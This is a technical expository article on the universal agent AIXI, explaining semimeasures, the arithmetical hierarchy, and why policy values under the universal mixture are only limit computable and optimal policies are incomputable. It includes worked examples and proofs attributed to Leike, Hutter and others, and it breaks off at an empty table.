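# Computable approximations of universal agents such as AIXI, and why policy values cannot be computed

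## Universal agents and degrees of computability

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. The agent considers every computer program that could be generating its experience, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward under that weighting. Marcus Hutter introduced the model as AIξ in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) and developed it further in the book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). It combines sequential decision theory, which gives the best action when the probabilities of outcomes are known, with the theory of induction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, which supplies those probabilities when they are unknown.

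No computer can run AIXI. Hutter's first paper states this and proposes a computable substitute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats AIXI as the upper bound on a formal measure of machine intelligence, and adds that neither the agent nor the measure is computable. For some incomputable quantities, a program can produce estimates that eventually come as close as anyone likes to the true value, but for others no such program exists.

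### Actions, percepts and rewards

The model treats the agent and its environment as two systems that exchange symbols in numbered steps. At step k, the agent sends an action aₖ, and the environment returns a percept eₖ consisting of an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ between 0 and 1. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor commands and whose observations are camera and sensor data. A human supervisor may provide the reward.

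The history h is the full record of past actions and percepts. A policy π gives the next action for every possible history. An environment ν gives the probability ν(e | h, a) of each next percept e after history h and action a. The next percept may depend on everything since the first step, so the agent may never meet the same situation twice.

Over an unlimited future the sum of rewards can be infinite, and there may be no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe an environment that pays only once, when the agent first takes a certain action, and pays 1 − 1/k if that happens at step k. Waiting one more step is always better, and waiting forever earns nothing. Discounting removes the problem. It multiplies the reward at step k by a weight γₖ, where the weights have a finite sum. Write Γₖ = γₖ + γₖ₊₁ + … for the weight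 still to come. The value of a policy is then its expected discounted future reward:

V_ν^π(h) = (1/Γₖ) · E[γₖrₖ + γₖ₊₁rₖ₊₁ + … | h]

The expectation is taken over the futures that π and ν generate together, and dividing by Γₖ keeps the value between 0 and 1. Policy evaluation means finding this value.

The effective horizon is the smallest number of steps j for which Γₖ₊ⱼ/Γₖ is at most ε, a chosen accuracy. Cutting a plan off there changes the value of any policy by at most ε. Under geometric discounting, where γₖ is the k-th power of a constant, the horizon is the same at every step. For ε = 0.01, it is 44 steps if the constant is 0.9 and 459 if it is 0.99. With γₖ = 1/k² and the same ε, the horizon grows with k and is roughly 99k steps at step k.

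### Environments that may stop

An environment, in this theory, is a program that reads actions, and perhaps coin flips, and prints percepts. Such a program may print ten percepts and then compute forever without printing an eleventh. Its probabilities for the eleventh percept add up to less than 1. A semimeasure is a probability assignment that allows for such a shortfall:

Σₑ ν(e | h, a) ≤ 1

The missing part is the chance that no further percept arrives.

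A universal theory cannot admit only environments that never stop, although that would be simpler. Sterkenburg (2026) shows why in *Solomonoff induction*, using an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor of binary sequences, we can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. This sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns it. So no computable predictor learns every computable sequence. A mixture of all the computable predictors learns them all, but it is not computable and so falls outside the class it mixes.

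Including programs that stop solves this problem. A computer can list all programs but not exactly those that run forever, and the mixture over the larger class belongs to that class. Solomonoff's 1964 paper contained mixtures of both kinds, and Leonid Levin made the one over all programs rigorous around 1970. The stopping programs have to stay in the mixture because, as Wyeth and Hutter note, no algorithm can filter them out.

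The meaning of the missing probability is debatable. It is commonly interpreted as the chance that the agent dies, after which it receives no more rewards but keeps those it has collected. Wyeth and Hutter illustrate this with a "perilous" environment in which action 1 gives a reward of 1, while action 2 has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before giving a reward and otherwise gives 2. These rewards lie outside the usual range. With discount weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always taking action 1 has a value of 1, while always taking action 2 has a value of only 2/3.

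Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability corresponds to a real chance of death. They suggest that it may equally well represent ignorance, since the hypothesis makes no further predictions. A cautious agent would then assume the worst possible continuation. If the smallest possible reward is 0, that continuation gives zero reward, and the value is the same as if the missing probability were a chance of death.

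### The universal mixture and AIXI

The universal mixture ξ is the weighted sum of all these environments:

ξ = Σ w(ν) · ν, with w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a description of it. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. These lengths depend on the programming language, or formally on the universal Turing machine, a machine that can run every program. Sterkenburg counts this dependence among the main challenges to Solomonoff's theory, because the probabilities that two such machines yield for a given sequence can differ by any ratio.

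As each percept arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies every weight by the probability that its environment gave to the percept, then divides by the sum of the results so that the new weights add up to 1. Solomonoff proved that the predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever a computable distribution μ generates the data. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) states that, for binary sequences, the expected squared errors summed over all time are at most ½ · ln 2 · K(μ) plus a constant. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, that is about 347 plus the constant. This bound applies only to prediction. An agent that predicts with ξ learns the value of the policy it follows, as Leike shows, but it may never learn that another policy would have earned more reward.

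AIXI is the policy with the highest value under ξ. Expectimax, the planning method behind it, alternates between averaging over percepts and maximising over actions:

aₖ = argmaxₐ Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) · [γₖr + maxₐ′ Σₑ′ ξ(e′ | hae, a′) · [γₖ₊₁r′ + … ]]

The calculation starts at the innermost bracket, at a fixed depth, with the best last action for every possible history, and then works back to the present. AIXI's plan over an infinite future is the limit of this calculation as the depth grows. Hutter (2003) wrote the formula differently, adding up all the rewards first and then multiplying the total by the probability of the whole sequence of percepts. The two forms can give different results only for environments that stop.

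### A worked example

This example has three toy environments and two actions, left and right. Each percept consists only of a reward of 0 or 1. The prior weights sum to 7/8, which the definition permits.

| Environment | Prior weight | After "left" | After "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | reward 1 with probability 3/4, otherwise 0 | reward 0 |
| B | 1/4 | reward 0 | reward 1 |
| C | 1/8 | stops with probability 1/2, otherwise reward 0 | stops with probability 1/2, otherwise reward 1 |

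We first consider an agent that plans only one step ahead. Left has an expected reward of 1/2 × 3/4 = 6/16, and right has 1/4 × 1 + 1/8 × 1/2 = 5/16, so the agent goes left. Suppose it receives 0. The probability of that percept was 1/4 in A, 1 in B and 1/2 in C. Multiplying these by the prior weights gives 1/8, 1/4 and 1/16, which sum to 7/16, so the new weights are 2/7, 4/7 and 1/7. Left is now worth 2/7 × 3/4 = 3/14 and right is worth 4/7 + 1/7 × 1/2 = 9/14, so the agent switches to right.

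An agent that plans for both steps, counting them equally, goes right first instead. If it goes left first, its expected immediate reward is 12/32. The best second action then adds 9/32 from the branch where the first reward was 1 and 9/32 from the branch where it was 0, for a total of 30/32. If it goes right first, its expected immediate reward is only 10/32, but the second step adds 12/32 from the branch with reward 0 and 9/32 from the branch with reward 1, for a total of 31/32. The gain comes from going right because this reveals for certain whether the environment is A, and expectimax accounts for it without a separate rule for exploration.

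The computation needed to evaluate a plan grows quickly with the plan's length. With two actions and two percepts, a plan of 44 steps has 4^44 branches, about 3 × 10^26. A computer with enough time could finish that calculation if it had the probabilities. The probabilities under ξ are harder to compute because they come from a sum over infinitely many programs, some of which will never print another percept.

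### Four kinds of function

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually halts. If a program H could do this, one could write a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses H to find out whether p halts when given its own text. D then loops forever if H answers that p halts, and halts if H answers that p loops. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H answers, so H's answer is wrong and no such H can exist.

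The halting problem does not put every related quantity equally far out of reach. In the table, p and q stand for programs.

| Kind of function | What some program can deliver | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | an estimate within any error bound one asks for | the discount weight 0.99^k |
| Lower semicomputable | estimates that only rise towards the value, with no error bound | 1 if p halts, 0 if it does not |
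| Upper semicomputable | estimates that only fall towards the value, with no error bound | the Kolmogorov complexity of a string |
| Limit computable | estimates that converge but may rise and fall, with no error bound | the number above for p, minus the same number for q |

To estimate whether a program p halts, an algorithm can run p and keep the estimate at 0 until p halts, then change it to 1. The estimate is eventually correct, but while it is 0, nobody can tell whether it is final.

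Solomonoff's prior M, the ancestor of ξ for an observer that takes no actions, has the same character. M(x) is the probability that a universal machine prints something beginning with the string x when its input is a series of fair coin flips. A program of length |p| turns up with probability 2^(−|p|), so

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), over the shortest inputs p that make the output begin with x

An algorithm can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel. In round n, it runs the first n programs for n steps each. Whenever a program finishes printing x, the algorithm adds that program's term to the estimate. A 5-bit program might print x early and bring the estimate to 1/32. If a 3-bit program prints x a million rounds later, the estimate jumps to 5/32. The estimate never falls, but one can never rule out another jump.

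The same procedure works for ξ. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concludes that ξ is lower semicomputable and therefore belongs to the class it mixes, while the AIXI agent built on it is not lower semicomputable. No program can compute the value of a policy under ξ either.

The probability that x continues with a 1 is the ratio M(x1)/M(x). The estimates of both terms rise during the computation, so the estimated ratio may go up or down, and the ratio is only limit computable. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no procedure can approach the ratio from below. If one could, a program could use it to extend a string with 1s until the estimated probability of another 1 passed 1/2, then write a 0, and repeat. The resulting sequence would be computable, so the predictions would have to converge on it, but they would give each of those 0s a probability below 1/2.

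### The arithmetical hierarchy

The arithmetical hierarchy ranks yes-or-no questions by the quantifiers needed to state them. Each question is written as a series of quantifiers followed by a check that a computer can always finish, such as whether program p has halted by step n. Questions at Σ levels begin with "there exists", those at Π levels begin with "for all", and the level number is the number of alternating blocks of quantifiers. A question is in Δ at a given level if it has both a Σ form and a Π form at that level.

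| Level | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | there exists n | Does p ever halt? |
| Π1 | for all n | Does p run forever? |
| Π2 | for all m there exists n | Does p keep printing new symbols forever? |
| Δ2 | both "exists, for all" and "for all, exists" | Does exactly one of p and q halt? |
| Δ3 | both "exists, for all, exists" and "for all, exists, for all" | Does exactly one of p and q keep printing forever? |

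*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) extends the ranking to functions using the question "is f(x) greater than q?", where q is a rational number. If f is computable, the question is in Δ1, so a program can decide it. The question is in Σ1 if f is lower semicomputable and in Δ2 if f is limit computable.

The Π2 example is the question of which environments never stop. It explains why excluding programs that stop makes the prior much harder to compute. Leike proves that, for some universal machines, the version of Solomonoff's prior that keeps only programs with infinite output is not even limit computable.

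Limit computability is the highest level that an ordinary computer can approach. A yes-or-no question is limit computable if a program can print one guess after another and eventually settle on the right answer. The answer is then yes exactly when there is a moment after which all guesses are yes, which is a Σ2 statement. It is also yes exactly when for every moment there is a later guess of yes, which is a Π2 statement, so the question is in Δ2. For a problem beyond Δ2, every program has some input on which its guesses settle on the wrong answer or never settle. Going higher requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that solves the halting problem on request.

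Leike and Hutter therefore require that any ideal of a perfect agent be limit computable. Such an ideal at least has an anytime algorithm, which a user can interrupt at any moment for a preliminary answer. Sterkenburg doubts that this makes the ideal attainable. Anyone who uses a limit computable predictor must decide when to stop refining and act. If a computable rule makes that decision, the result is a computable predictor, and by Putnam's argument there are computable sequences it will never learn. If no computable rule makes it, a computer cannot carry out the method. The objection does not change the ranking, but it makes limit computability only a rather weak minimum requirement for a useful ideal.

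## Why the value of a policy cannot be computed

### A known environment that never ends

A computer can find the value of a policy if the environment is known and always returns another percept. It lists every sequence of percepts up to the effective horizon, multiplies the probability of each sequence by its total discounted reward, and adds up the results. It doesn't need to list different actions because the policy fixes them. With γₖ = 0.9^k and two possible percepts, a sum over the next 29 steps covers 2^29 sequences, about 537 million. The result is at most 0.9^29 ≈ 0.047 too low, because later rewards can't add more than that.

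The computer also needs the probability of each percept. In an environment that never ends, Leike notes, it is enough for these probabilities to be lower semicomputable, because they add up to 1. Suppose there are three possible percepts and the rising estimates of their probabilities have reached 0.30, 0.40 and 0.29. These sum to 0.99, so none of them can rise by more than 0.01, and this margin shrinks toward zero as the computer keeps running. In an environment that may stop, no general method can tell whether the missing 0.01 belongs to a percept that a slow computation has yet to output or is the chance that no percept comes.

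### What the universal mixture changes

Cutting the sum off after 29 steps works equally well for the universal mixture ξ, since the discount weights are the same. The value is therefore incomputable because of the probabilities ξ assigns, not because the future is infinite.

Write ξ(h) for the probability that ξ gives to all the percepts in the history h, given the actions in h. The value of a policy π after h is a quotient:

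V_ξ^π(h) = N / (Γₖ · ξ(h)), with N = Σ γᵢ · rᵢ · ξ(h eₖ … eᵢ)

The sum runs over all steps i from k onwards and all percept sequences eₖ … eᵢ, where the policy π chooses the actions. The factor Γₖ is easy to compute for ordinary discounting. For example, it is 10 · 0.9^k when γₖ = 0.9^k. But N and ξ(h) are only lower semicomputable.

Like the ratio M(x1)/M(x), the estimated value can therefore rise or fall during the computation. Suppose the computation has so far found one program, with weight 1/64, that prints the percepts in h and then rewards of 1 forever. It later finds a second program, with weight 1/16, that prints h and then rewards of 0. After that, it finds a third, with weight 1/4, that prints h and then rewards of 3/4.

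| Programs found | Estimate of N/Γₖ | Estimate of ξ(h) | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1/64 | 1/64 | 1 |
| first and second | 1/64 | 5/64 | 0.20 |
| all three | 13/64 | 21/64 | 0.62 |

The estimates converge because both parts converge and ξ(h) is never zero. Leike and Hutter conclude that the value is limit computable. The estimates have no error bound, because more programs may still print h.

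Leaving out the division by ξ(h) makes approximation from below possible again. The estimate of the numerator N only rises during the computation. For a given history, the denominator is the same for every policy, so ranking policies by N gives the same order as ranking them by value. Wyeth and Hutter point out that a policy that is optimal from the start remains optimal later, except after histories of probability zero, so an agent need not compute the quotient to act well. Programs that prove lower bounds on their own value, as in Hutter's AIXItl, rely on approximation from below.

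However, the numerator alone is little help in estimating the value. Since ξ(h) is at most 1, N/Γₖ is a lower bound on the value, but it can never exceed ξ(h). After 100 percepts as unpredictable as coin flips, ξ(h) is about 2^(−100), so the lower bound is practically zero whether the policy is worth 0.9 or 0.1.

Approach from below also depends on non-negative rewards. If rewards can be −1, a program that the computation finds late may add a negative term to N and lower the estimate. Shifting the rewards, for example by replacing r with (r + 1)/2, makes them non-negative. In an environment that never ends, this changes the value of every policy in the same way, so the ranking stays the same. In an environment that may end, the ranking can change, because with non-negative rewards ending the interaction is never better than continuing it. Suppose that staying gives a reward of −1/2 at every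 step and leaving ends the interaction at once. Leaving is then worth 0, which is better than the −1/2 for staying. After the shift, leaving is still worth 0, but staying is worth 1/4 and becomes the better choice.

### A rough estimate would solve the halting problem

No method can tell good policies from bad ones in general, so a cleverer method can't make up for the lack of an error bound. Leike and Hutter constructed an environment that shows this, as part of a proof about near-optimal policies. Their proof concerns the choice between two actions, but the construction also settles the simpler problem of evaluating one fixed policy.

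All programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The environment ν gives percepts the same probabilities as ξ until the observations so far are n − 1 ones followed by a zero, which selects program n. If the agent then takes action α, it gets a reward of 1/2 at every later step. If it takes action β, ν first runs program n. If that program halts, ν returns a reward of 1 at every later step. If the program runs forever, ν never returns another percept.

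This is a legitimate member of the class that ξ mixes. Its probabilities are lower semicomputable, because an algorithm can keep the probability of the next percept at 0 until program n halts and then raise it. Leike and Hutter define a new mixture in which ν has a large weight:

ξ′ = ½ · ν + ⅛ · ξ

The new mixture is universal too, since every environment in ξ keeps at least an eighth of its weight.

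Consider the policy that always plays β, and a history h whose observations are n − 1 ones followed by a zero. ν and ξ give every percept in h the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights in the ratio 4 to 1, and the posterior weights are 4/5 for ν and 1/5 for ξ. If program n halts, the policy earns 1 at every step in ν, so its value under ξ′ is at least 4/5. If program n never halts, the policy earns nothing in ν, so its value under ξ′ is at most 1/5, the most ξ can contribute.

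A method that estimates values to within 0.3 would therefore decide the halting problem, because its estimate for the history for program n would be above or below 1/2 depending on whether n halts. Since the halting problem is unsolvable, no program can estimate these values even this roughly. The result does not depend on the length of the future. Leike and Hutter state their proof for an agent with only one step left, and Leike's thesis gives a version with discounting.

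The limit computation still converges to the right value here, but nobody can tell whether its latest estimate is close to final.

ν has this large weight only if the universal machine is specially chosen. The machine might, for example, run ν when its first input bit is 0, and pass the rest of the input to an ordinary universal machine when the first three bits are all 1. On an ordinary machine, the program for ν might be 500 bits long. Whether program n halts would then change the value by at most about 2^(−500), and the unknown contributions of other environments would hide the difference.

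For ordinary machines, a different argument rules out rough estimates. It uses the same technique as Leike's proof that AIXI is incomputable on every universal machine. Suppose a program could estimate the value of some computable policy to within 0.3 after every history, with a constant discount factor of 0.9. We can then build an environment that works in blocks of 29 steps. At the start of each block, it runs the program on the history so far. If the estimate is above 1/2, every reward in the block is 0. Otherwise, every reward is 1. The true value at the start of a block is therefore below 0.05 when the estimate is above 1/2, and above 0.95 otherwise.

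This environment is computable and never ends, so it has some positive weight w in ξ. As the history h grows, ξ(h) can only fall, but it never falls below w. It therefore converges to a positive limit, so ξ eventually predicts each new block almost with certainty. The value under ξ is then close to the true value, and an estimate within 0.3 of the value under ξ would lie on the same side of 1/2 as the true value. By construction, the estimate always lies on the other side, so the estimating program cannot exist.

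For its special machine, the halting construction proves the stronger result that anyone who could estimate values could also solve the halting problem. Conversely, for every machine, someone with a halting oracle could estimate values. They could ask whether the estimate of N ever exceeds a given number, narrow N down by repeated halving, do the same for ξ(h), and divide. Evaluating a policy is therefore no harder than the halting problem if the value counts all rewards.

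### Counting only histories that never end

Hutter's 2005 book defines the value of an infinite future with the other formula mentioned earlier, which adds up all the rewards before multiplying by a probability. Here W denotes that definition and V the one used so far (Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper uses the letters the other way round):

V_ν^π(h) = (1/Γₖ) · lim Σ [γₖ · rₖ · ν(eₖ | h) + … + γₘ · rₘ · ν(eₖ … eₘ | h)]

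W_ν^π(h) = (1/Γₖ) · lim Σ (γₖrₖ + … + γₘrₘ) · ν(eₖ … eₘ | h)

In both formulas, m grows without limit, each sum runs over the possible percepts, and π chooses the actions. V multiplies each reward by the probability that the interaction lasts long enough for the agent to receive it. W multiplies every reward by the probability that the interaction reaches step m, so in the limit it counts only the rewards in histories that never end.

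Leike and Hutter give an environment in which the two definitions lead to different choices. Action α gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. Action β gives a small reward, say 0.01, followed by rewards of 0 forever. With a discount constant of 0.9, the first step carries a tenth of the total weight.

| First action | V | W |
|---|---|---|
| α: reward 1, then the end | 0.1 | 0 |
| β: reward 0.01, then 0 forever | 0.001 | 0.001 |

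An agent that maximises W takes β and gives up 99% of the reward it could have had. It would make the same choice even if the small reward were closer to 0.

An agent that maximises W can have no reason to prefer higher rewards if every step carries a small risk of the environment ending. Suppose the environment has a 1% chance of ending before each percept and otherwise gives a reward of 1. The value V is then about 0.91, but W is 0 because the chance of surviving forever is zero. W would also be 0 if the rewards were only 1/2.

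Leike explains that W is the more natural definition for someone who starts from minimax search, which programs for games such as chess use to look ahead. The problem arises only because environments in this theory can end. Leike and Hutter take no position on whether it is reasonable to believe an environment might end. They prefer V because W is harder to compute.

Lengthening the horizon m only adds non-negative terms to the sum for V. To confirm that the numerator of V exceeds a number q, it is therefore enough to find one horizon and one stage of the computation at which the estimate exceeds q. This is a "there exists" statement, at level Σ1. For W, a longer horizon adds new rewards but also removes all the earlier rewards from histories that have ended before the new horizon, so a high estimate at one horizon does not give a lower bound on W. To confirm that W is at least q, one must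 show that for every margin δ and every horizon there is a later horizon at which the sum exceeds q − δ. This is a "for all, there exists" statement, at level Π2.

A variation of the halting construction shows that this extra difficulty is real. Suppose that after action β, the environment runs program n and returns a reward of 1 each time the program prints a symbol. Under the special mixture, W for the policy that always plays β is at least 4/5 if program n prints forever and at most 1/5 if it ever stops printing. We could therefore use a rough estimate of W to decide whether a program prints forever. This is a Π2 question that is not limit computable, so W is not limit computable for this machine.

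Unlike W, V depends mostly on the first few dozen symbols in the same environment. If program n prints 40 symbols and then stops, the policy collects 1 − 0.9^40, or about 98.5%, of the reward it would get from a program that prints forever. But whether a program prints even 29 symbols is a halting question. W has no effective horizon, since an ending at step one million cancels the reward from step one.

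With non-negative rewards, the results for a computable policy are as follows.

| What we want to know | V | W |
|---|---|---|
| Value in a known computable environment that never ends | computable | computable, and equal to V |
| Numerator of the value under ξ | lower semicomputable | Π2 |
| Value under ξ | limit computable | Π2 |

### Expected values when probabilities do not add up to 1

The formula for V adds up rewards step by step, so it does not cover an agent whose goal is something other than a sum of rewards. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral to extend it to any utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible infinite history. Gustave Choquet introduced this integral in 1954 for probabilities that need not be additive.

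The ordinary expected value of a non-negative quantity f can be written as an integral over thresholds b:

E[f] = ∫ P(f ≥ b) db, for b from 0 to infinity

The Choquet integral replaces P with the semimeasure ν. The only difficulty is deciding how histories that end contribute to ν(f ≥ b). Wyeth and Hutter count such a history only if every possible continuation would reach the threshold b. An agent that uses the integral therefore values each ended history as if the worst possible continuation had followed.

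If f is the discounted sum of rewards and the possible rewards are non-negative and include 0, the Choquet integral equals V, because the worst continuation then adds nothing. If 0 is not a possible reward, the two can rank policies differently. In the perilous environment described earlier, the safe policy has a value of 1 and the risky policy 2/3. The only rewards in that environment are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation after an ending still gives 1 at every step. This adds 2/3 to the Choquet integral of the risky policy, raising it to 4/3, while the integral of the safe policy is still 1.

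Wyeth and Hutter prove that the integral is lower semicomputable if the probabilities of histories under the policy and environment together are lower semicomputable, and the utility function is non-negative, lower semicomputable and continuous. Continuity means that a long enough initial part of a history determines its utility to any desired precision. A discounted sum of rewards is continuous, but a utility of 1 for pressing a button at some point and 0 for never pressing it is discontinuous, because both outcomes are still possible after any number of steps without a press.

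The reason for the result also explains why the sign of rewards mattered earlier. At every stage of the computation, some probability belongs to histories that seem to end. As slow programs print further percepts, part of this probability moves to longer histories. If an ended history has the utility of its worst continuation, this move cannot lower the estimate. If rewards are negative and everything after an ending has utility 0, the agent's death may have higher utility than some continuations, so the move can lower the estimate. Wyeth and Hutter note that negating a set of non-negative rewards makes the value upper semicomputable and typically no longer lower semicomputable.

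This makes the Choquet integral convenient to compute with, but it does not show that agents should be pessimistic. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that treating the missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. They suggest looking for a well-founded way to redistribute that probability instead.

### Planning with hidden states

Undecidability also appears in a much smaller class of problems. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, has a finite number of states and known probabilities for moving between them, but the agent sees only signals that may not reveal the current state. A robot that cannot tell two identical corridors apart faces such a problem. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, proved that no algorithm can always decide whether a POMDP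 has a policy whose value over an infinite future exceeds a given threshold. The result holds with and without discounting. They presented a first version in 1999.

With discounting, this problem is much milder than evaluation under ξ. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) shows that an algorithm can approximate the best discounted value to any precision. If rewards have size at most R and the discount constant is γ, ignoring everything after N steps changes the discounted sum by at most γ^N · R/(1 − γ), and the best value over N steps is computable. If the best value is above 0.7, the algorithm can confirm this, because its lower bound will eventually pass 0.7. If the best value is exactly 0.7, the algorithm keeps refining its estimate forever and never determines whether the value is above 0.7.

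Without discounting, approximation also fails in POMDPs. Latha and colleagues describe POMDPs that encode the halting problem, with two fixed probabilities a < b. If a certain simple machine halts, some policy reaches a target state with probability above b. If it does not halt, every policy reaches that state with probability at most a. This is possible even when the agent receives no information, so that a deterministic plan is just a list of actions.

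The difficulty in POMDPs comes from searching over infinitely many policies. The value of a single computable policy with discounting can be computed to any accuracy by summing up to the effective horizon, because the probabilities are known and the process never ends, but under ξ the value of the same policy with the same discounting is not computable.

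## Why choosing the best action is harder than estimating its value

AIXI only has to pick the action with the highest value, not calculate each action's value. Choosing can still be harder than estimating, because two actions may have exactly the same value.

### Ties between actions

V*(h, a) is the highest value any policy can achieve under ξ after history h if its next action is a. Leike and Hutter prove that V* is limit computable, like the value of a fixed policy. The numerator now includes a maximum over actions, but the maximum of rising estimates also rises, so the numerator is still lower semicomputable.

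Suppose a program keeps refining its estimates of V* for the actions left and right, and always outputs the action with the higher estimate. If the true values are 0.65 and 0.60, both estimates eventually stay within 0.02 of them, and from then on the program always outputs left. If both values are exactly 0.65, the estimates may keep overtaking each other forever, so the program may never settle on an action even though both are optimal. It also cannot detect the tie, because the true values could always differ by less than the remaining error.

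A rule for breaking ties can make an optimal agent's choice uncomputable, even in a known environment that never ends. Suppose the first few observations encode a program p. Going left then gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. Going right gives the same rewards, except that if p halts after exactly n steps, the reward after n steps is 1. A computer can find both values to any precision by running p up to the effective horizon, but right is better only if p halts. An optimal agent that goes left whenever there is a tie would therefore solve the halting problem.

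An agent that goes right whenever there is a tie has no difficulty here, since right is never worse. But a variation on a construction by Leike shows that in some lower semicomputable environments no tie-breaking rule helps. It uses a numbered list of all programs that print an endless series of guesses, each "left" or "right". The first observations select program n from this list, and the environment draws a hidden number i, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. If the agent goes left, the environment runs program n on the history so far and waits for a guess of "right" in some round after round i. If the agent goes right, the environment waits for a guess of "left" after round i instead. Once the guess comes, the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step. If it never comes, the agent gets no further percept.

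Suppose program n guesses "left" in every round from round 10 onwards. Going right is then better, because it earns the full reward whatever i is, while going left earns nothing if i is 9 or more, which has probability 1/256. By the same reasoning, left is better if the program settles on "right". Every guessing program that settles therefore settles on the worse action in the history that selects it, so no optimal policy for this environment is limit computable.

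Leike and Hutter prove that if V* is in Δn, some optimal policy is in Δn+1, so choosing an optimal action requires at most one more level of the arithmetical hierarchy than estimating its value. For example, suppose an agent chooses between left and right, and goes left if their values are tied. It goes right exactly when there are a positive gap and a round after which the estimate for right always exceeds the estimate for left by at least that gap. This condition is Σ2, and its negation, the condition for going left, is Π2. With more actions, the test for each action combines Σ2 and Π2 conditions, so it is in Δ3.

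### Accepting a small loss

Agents rarely need to know whether two values are exactly equal. An ε-optimal policy may choose either action when the difference in value is small enough, and Leike and Hutter prove that this tolerance removes the extra level. If V* is in Δn, then some ε-optimal policy is too, and AIXI therefore has a limit computable ε-optimal version. Wyeth and Hutter note that the proof requires only limit computable values, so having lower semicomputable values does not directly improve the result.

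Leike and Hutter's proof rounds the values to a grid with a spacing of ε/2. A program can achieve the same effect with a margin δ for changing its mind, and this version is easier to follow as an anytime algorithm. For a given history, the program stores:

- the percept sequences that the environment programs have printed so far
- an estimated value for each action
- its current choice.

In round m, the program updates its estimate of ξ as described earlier and recalculates each action's value by expectimax to depth m. It switches to another action only if that action's estimated value exceeds that of the current choice by more than δ.

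In this example, the true value of both actions is 0.65 and δ is 0.05.

| Round | Estimate for left | Estimate for right | Action with the higher estimate | Choice with the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.50 | left | left |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.61 | right | left |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.66 | right | right |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.64 | left | right |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.65 | right | right |

The choice always stops changing eventually. At some point all estimates stay within δ/4 of the true values, and each switch after that raises the true value of the chosen action by more than δ/2. Since values lie between 0 and 1, fewer than 2/δ of these switches can occur (fewer than 40 in the example). The final choice is at most δ worse than the best action.

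The policy may lose δ at every step, and these losses can add up. With γₖ = 0.9^k, the total is at most δ + 0.9δ + 0.81δ + … = 10δ, so a 0.1-optimal policy needs a margin of about 0.01. A margin that shrinks over time works for any discount function. If the margin is ε · 2^(−k) at step k, the total loss from step k onwards is at most ε · 2^(1−k), which approaches zero. Leike and Hutter point out that ε may shrink at any computable rate without making the policy harder to compute. The margin is still positive at every step, so the program settles after every history.

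The user never learns when this has happened. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes a limit computation as accurate "to arbitrary but unknown precision". A computable rule that always identified a safe time to stop would turn the anytime algorithm into a computable ε-optimal policy, and no such policy exists, as shown below.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) examines how much anytime prediction algorithms can gain from more time. Stopping one after a fixed time yields a computable predictor, which can be described by the original program, the time limit and a little extra code. A universal mixture therefore already gives this predictor considerable weight if the time limit has a short description. The paper concludes that an anytime algorithm can gain substantially only after "an unfathomable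 amount of time". The relevant times are on the scale of the busy beaver numbers, the longest running times of halting programs of each length, which grow faster than any computable function.

Cutting the algorithm off after a fixed time also gives a computable agent, which Leike considers a simpler approximation of AIXI than Hutter's AIXItl.

### Why no version of AIXI is computable

Leike and Hutter show by contradiction that AIXI is incomputable for every universal machine.

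1. Suppose a program computes AIXI's action after every history. Call this policy π.
2. We build an environment μ that contains this program and uses it to work out what π would do at each step. The reward is 0 as long as the agent has always done the same as π. From the first deviation onwards, the reward is 1 forever.
3. This environment is computable and never ends, so it has a positive weight w(μ) in ξ. Percepts that μ predicts with certainty cannot lower that weight.
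4. Now let AIXI act in μ. It follows π and receives only rewards of 0. Since an agent that predicts with ξ learns the value of its own policy, the value of π under ξ converges to 0. At some step it falls below w(μ).
5. Deviating at that step would earn a reward of 1 forever in μ, so its value under ξ is at least w(μ). This is more than the value of π, so π is not optimal, which contradicts the first step.

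This argument requires π to be computable, and AIXI is not. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that environments containing AIXI agents therefore fall outside the class that ξ mixes over, though other classes can contain their own optimal agents.

The proof barely applies to ε-optimal policies, because if w(μ) is 2^(−500), AIXI may gain only about that much by deviating. With a constant discount factor, however, a similar argument applies to them too. Let π be any computable policy, and let the environment give a reward of 1 at every step where the agent's action differs from that of π, and 0 otherwise. After a long history in which coin flips chose the actions, the agent has tried both actions many times, so ξ predicts the results of any plan up to the effective horizon almost perfectly. Under ξ, following π from then on has a value close to 0, and always doing the opposite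 has a value close to 1. An ε-optimal policy must do well after every history, including those it would not produce, so π is not ε-optimal for any ε below 1.

The table gives the known bounds when the value counts all rewards. A policy is Σ1-hard if a program able to look up the policy's actions could solve the halting problem, and Π2-hard if such a program could decide whether any given program keeps printing forever.

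| Agent | Exactly optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
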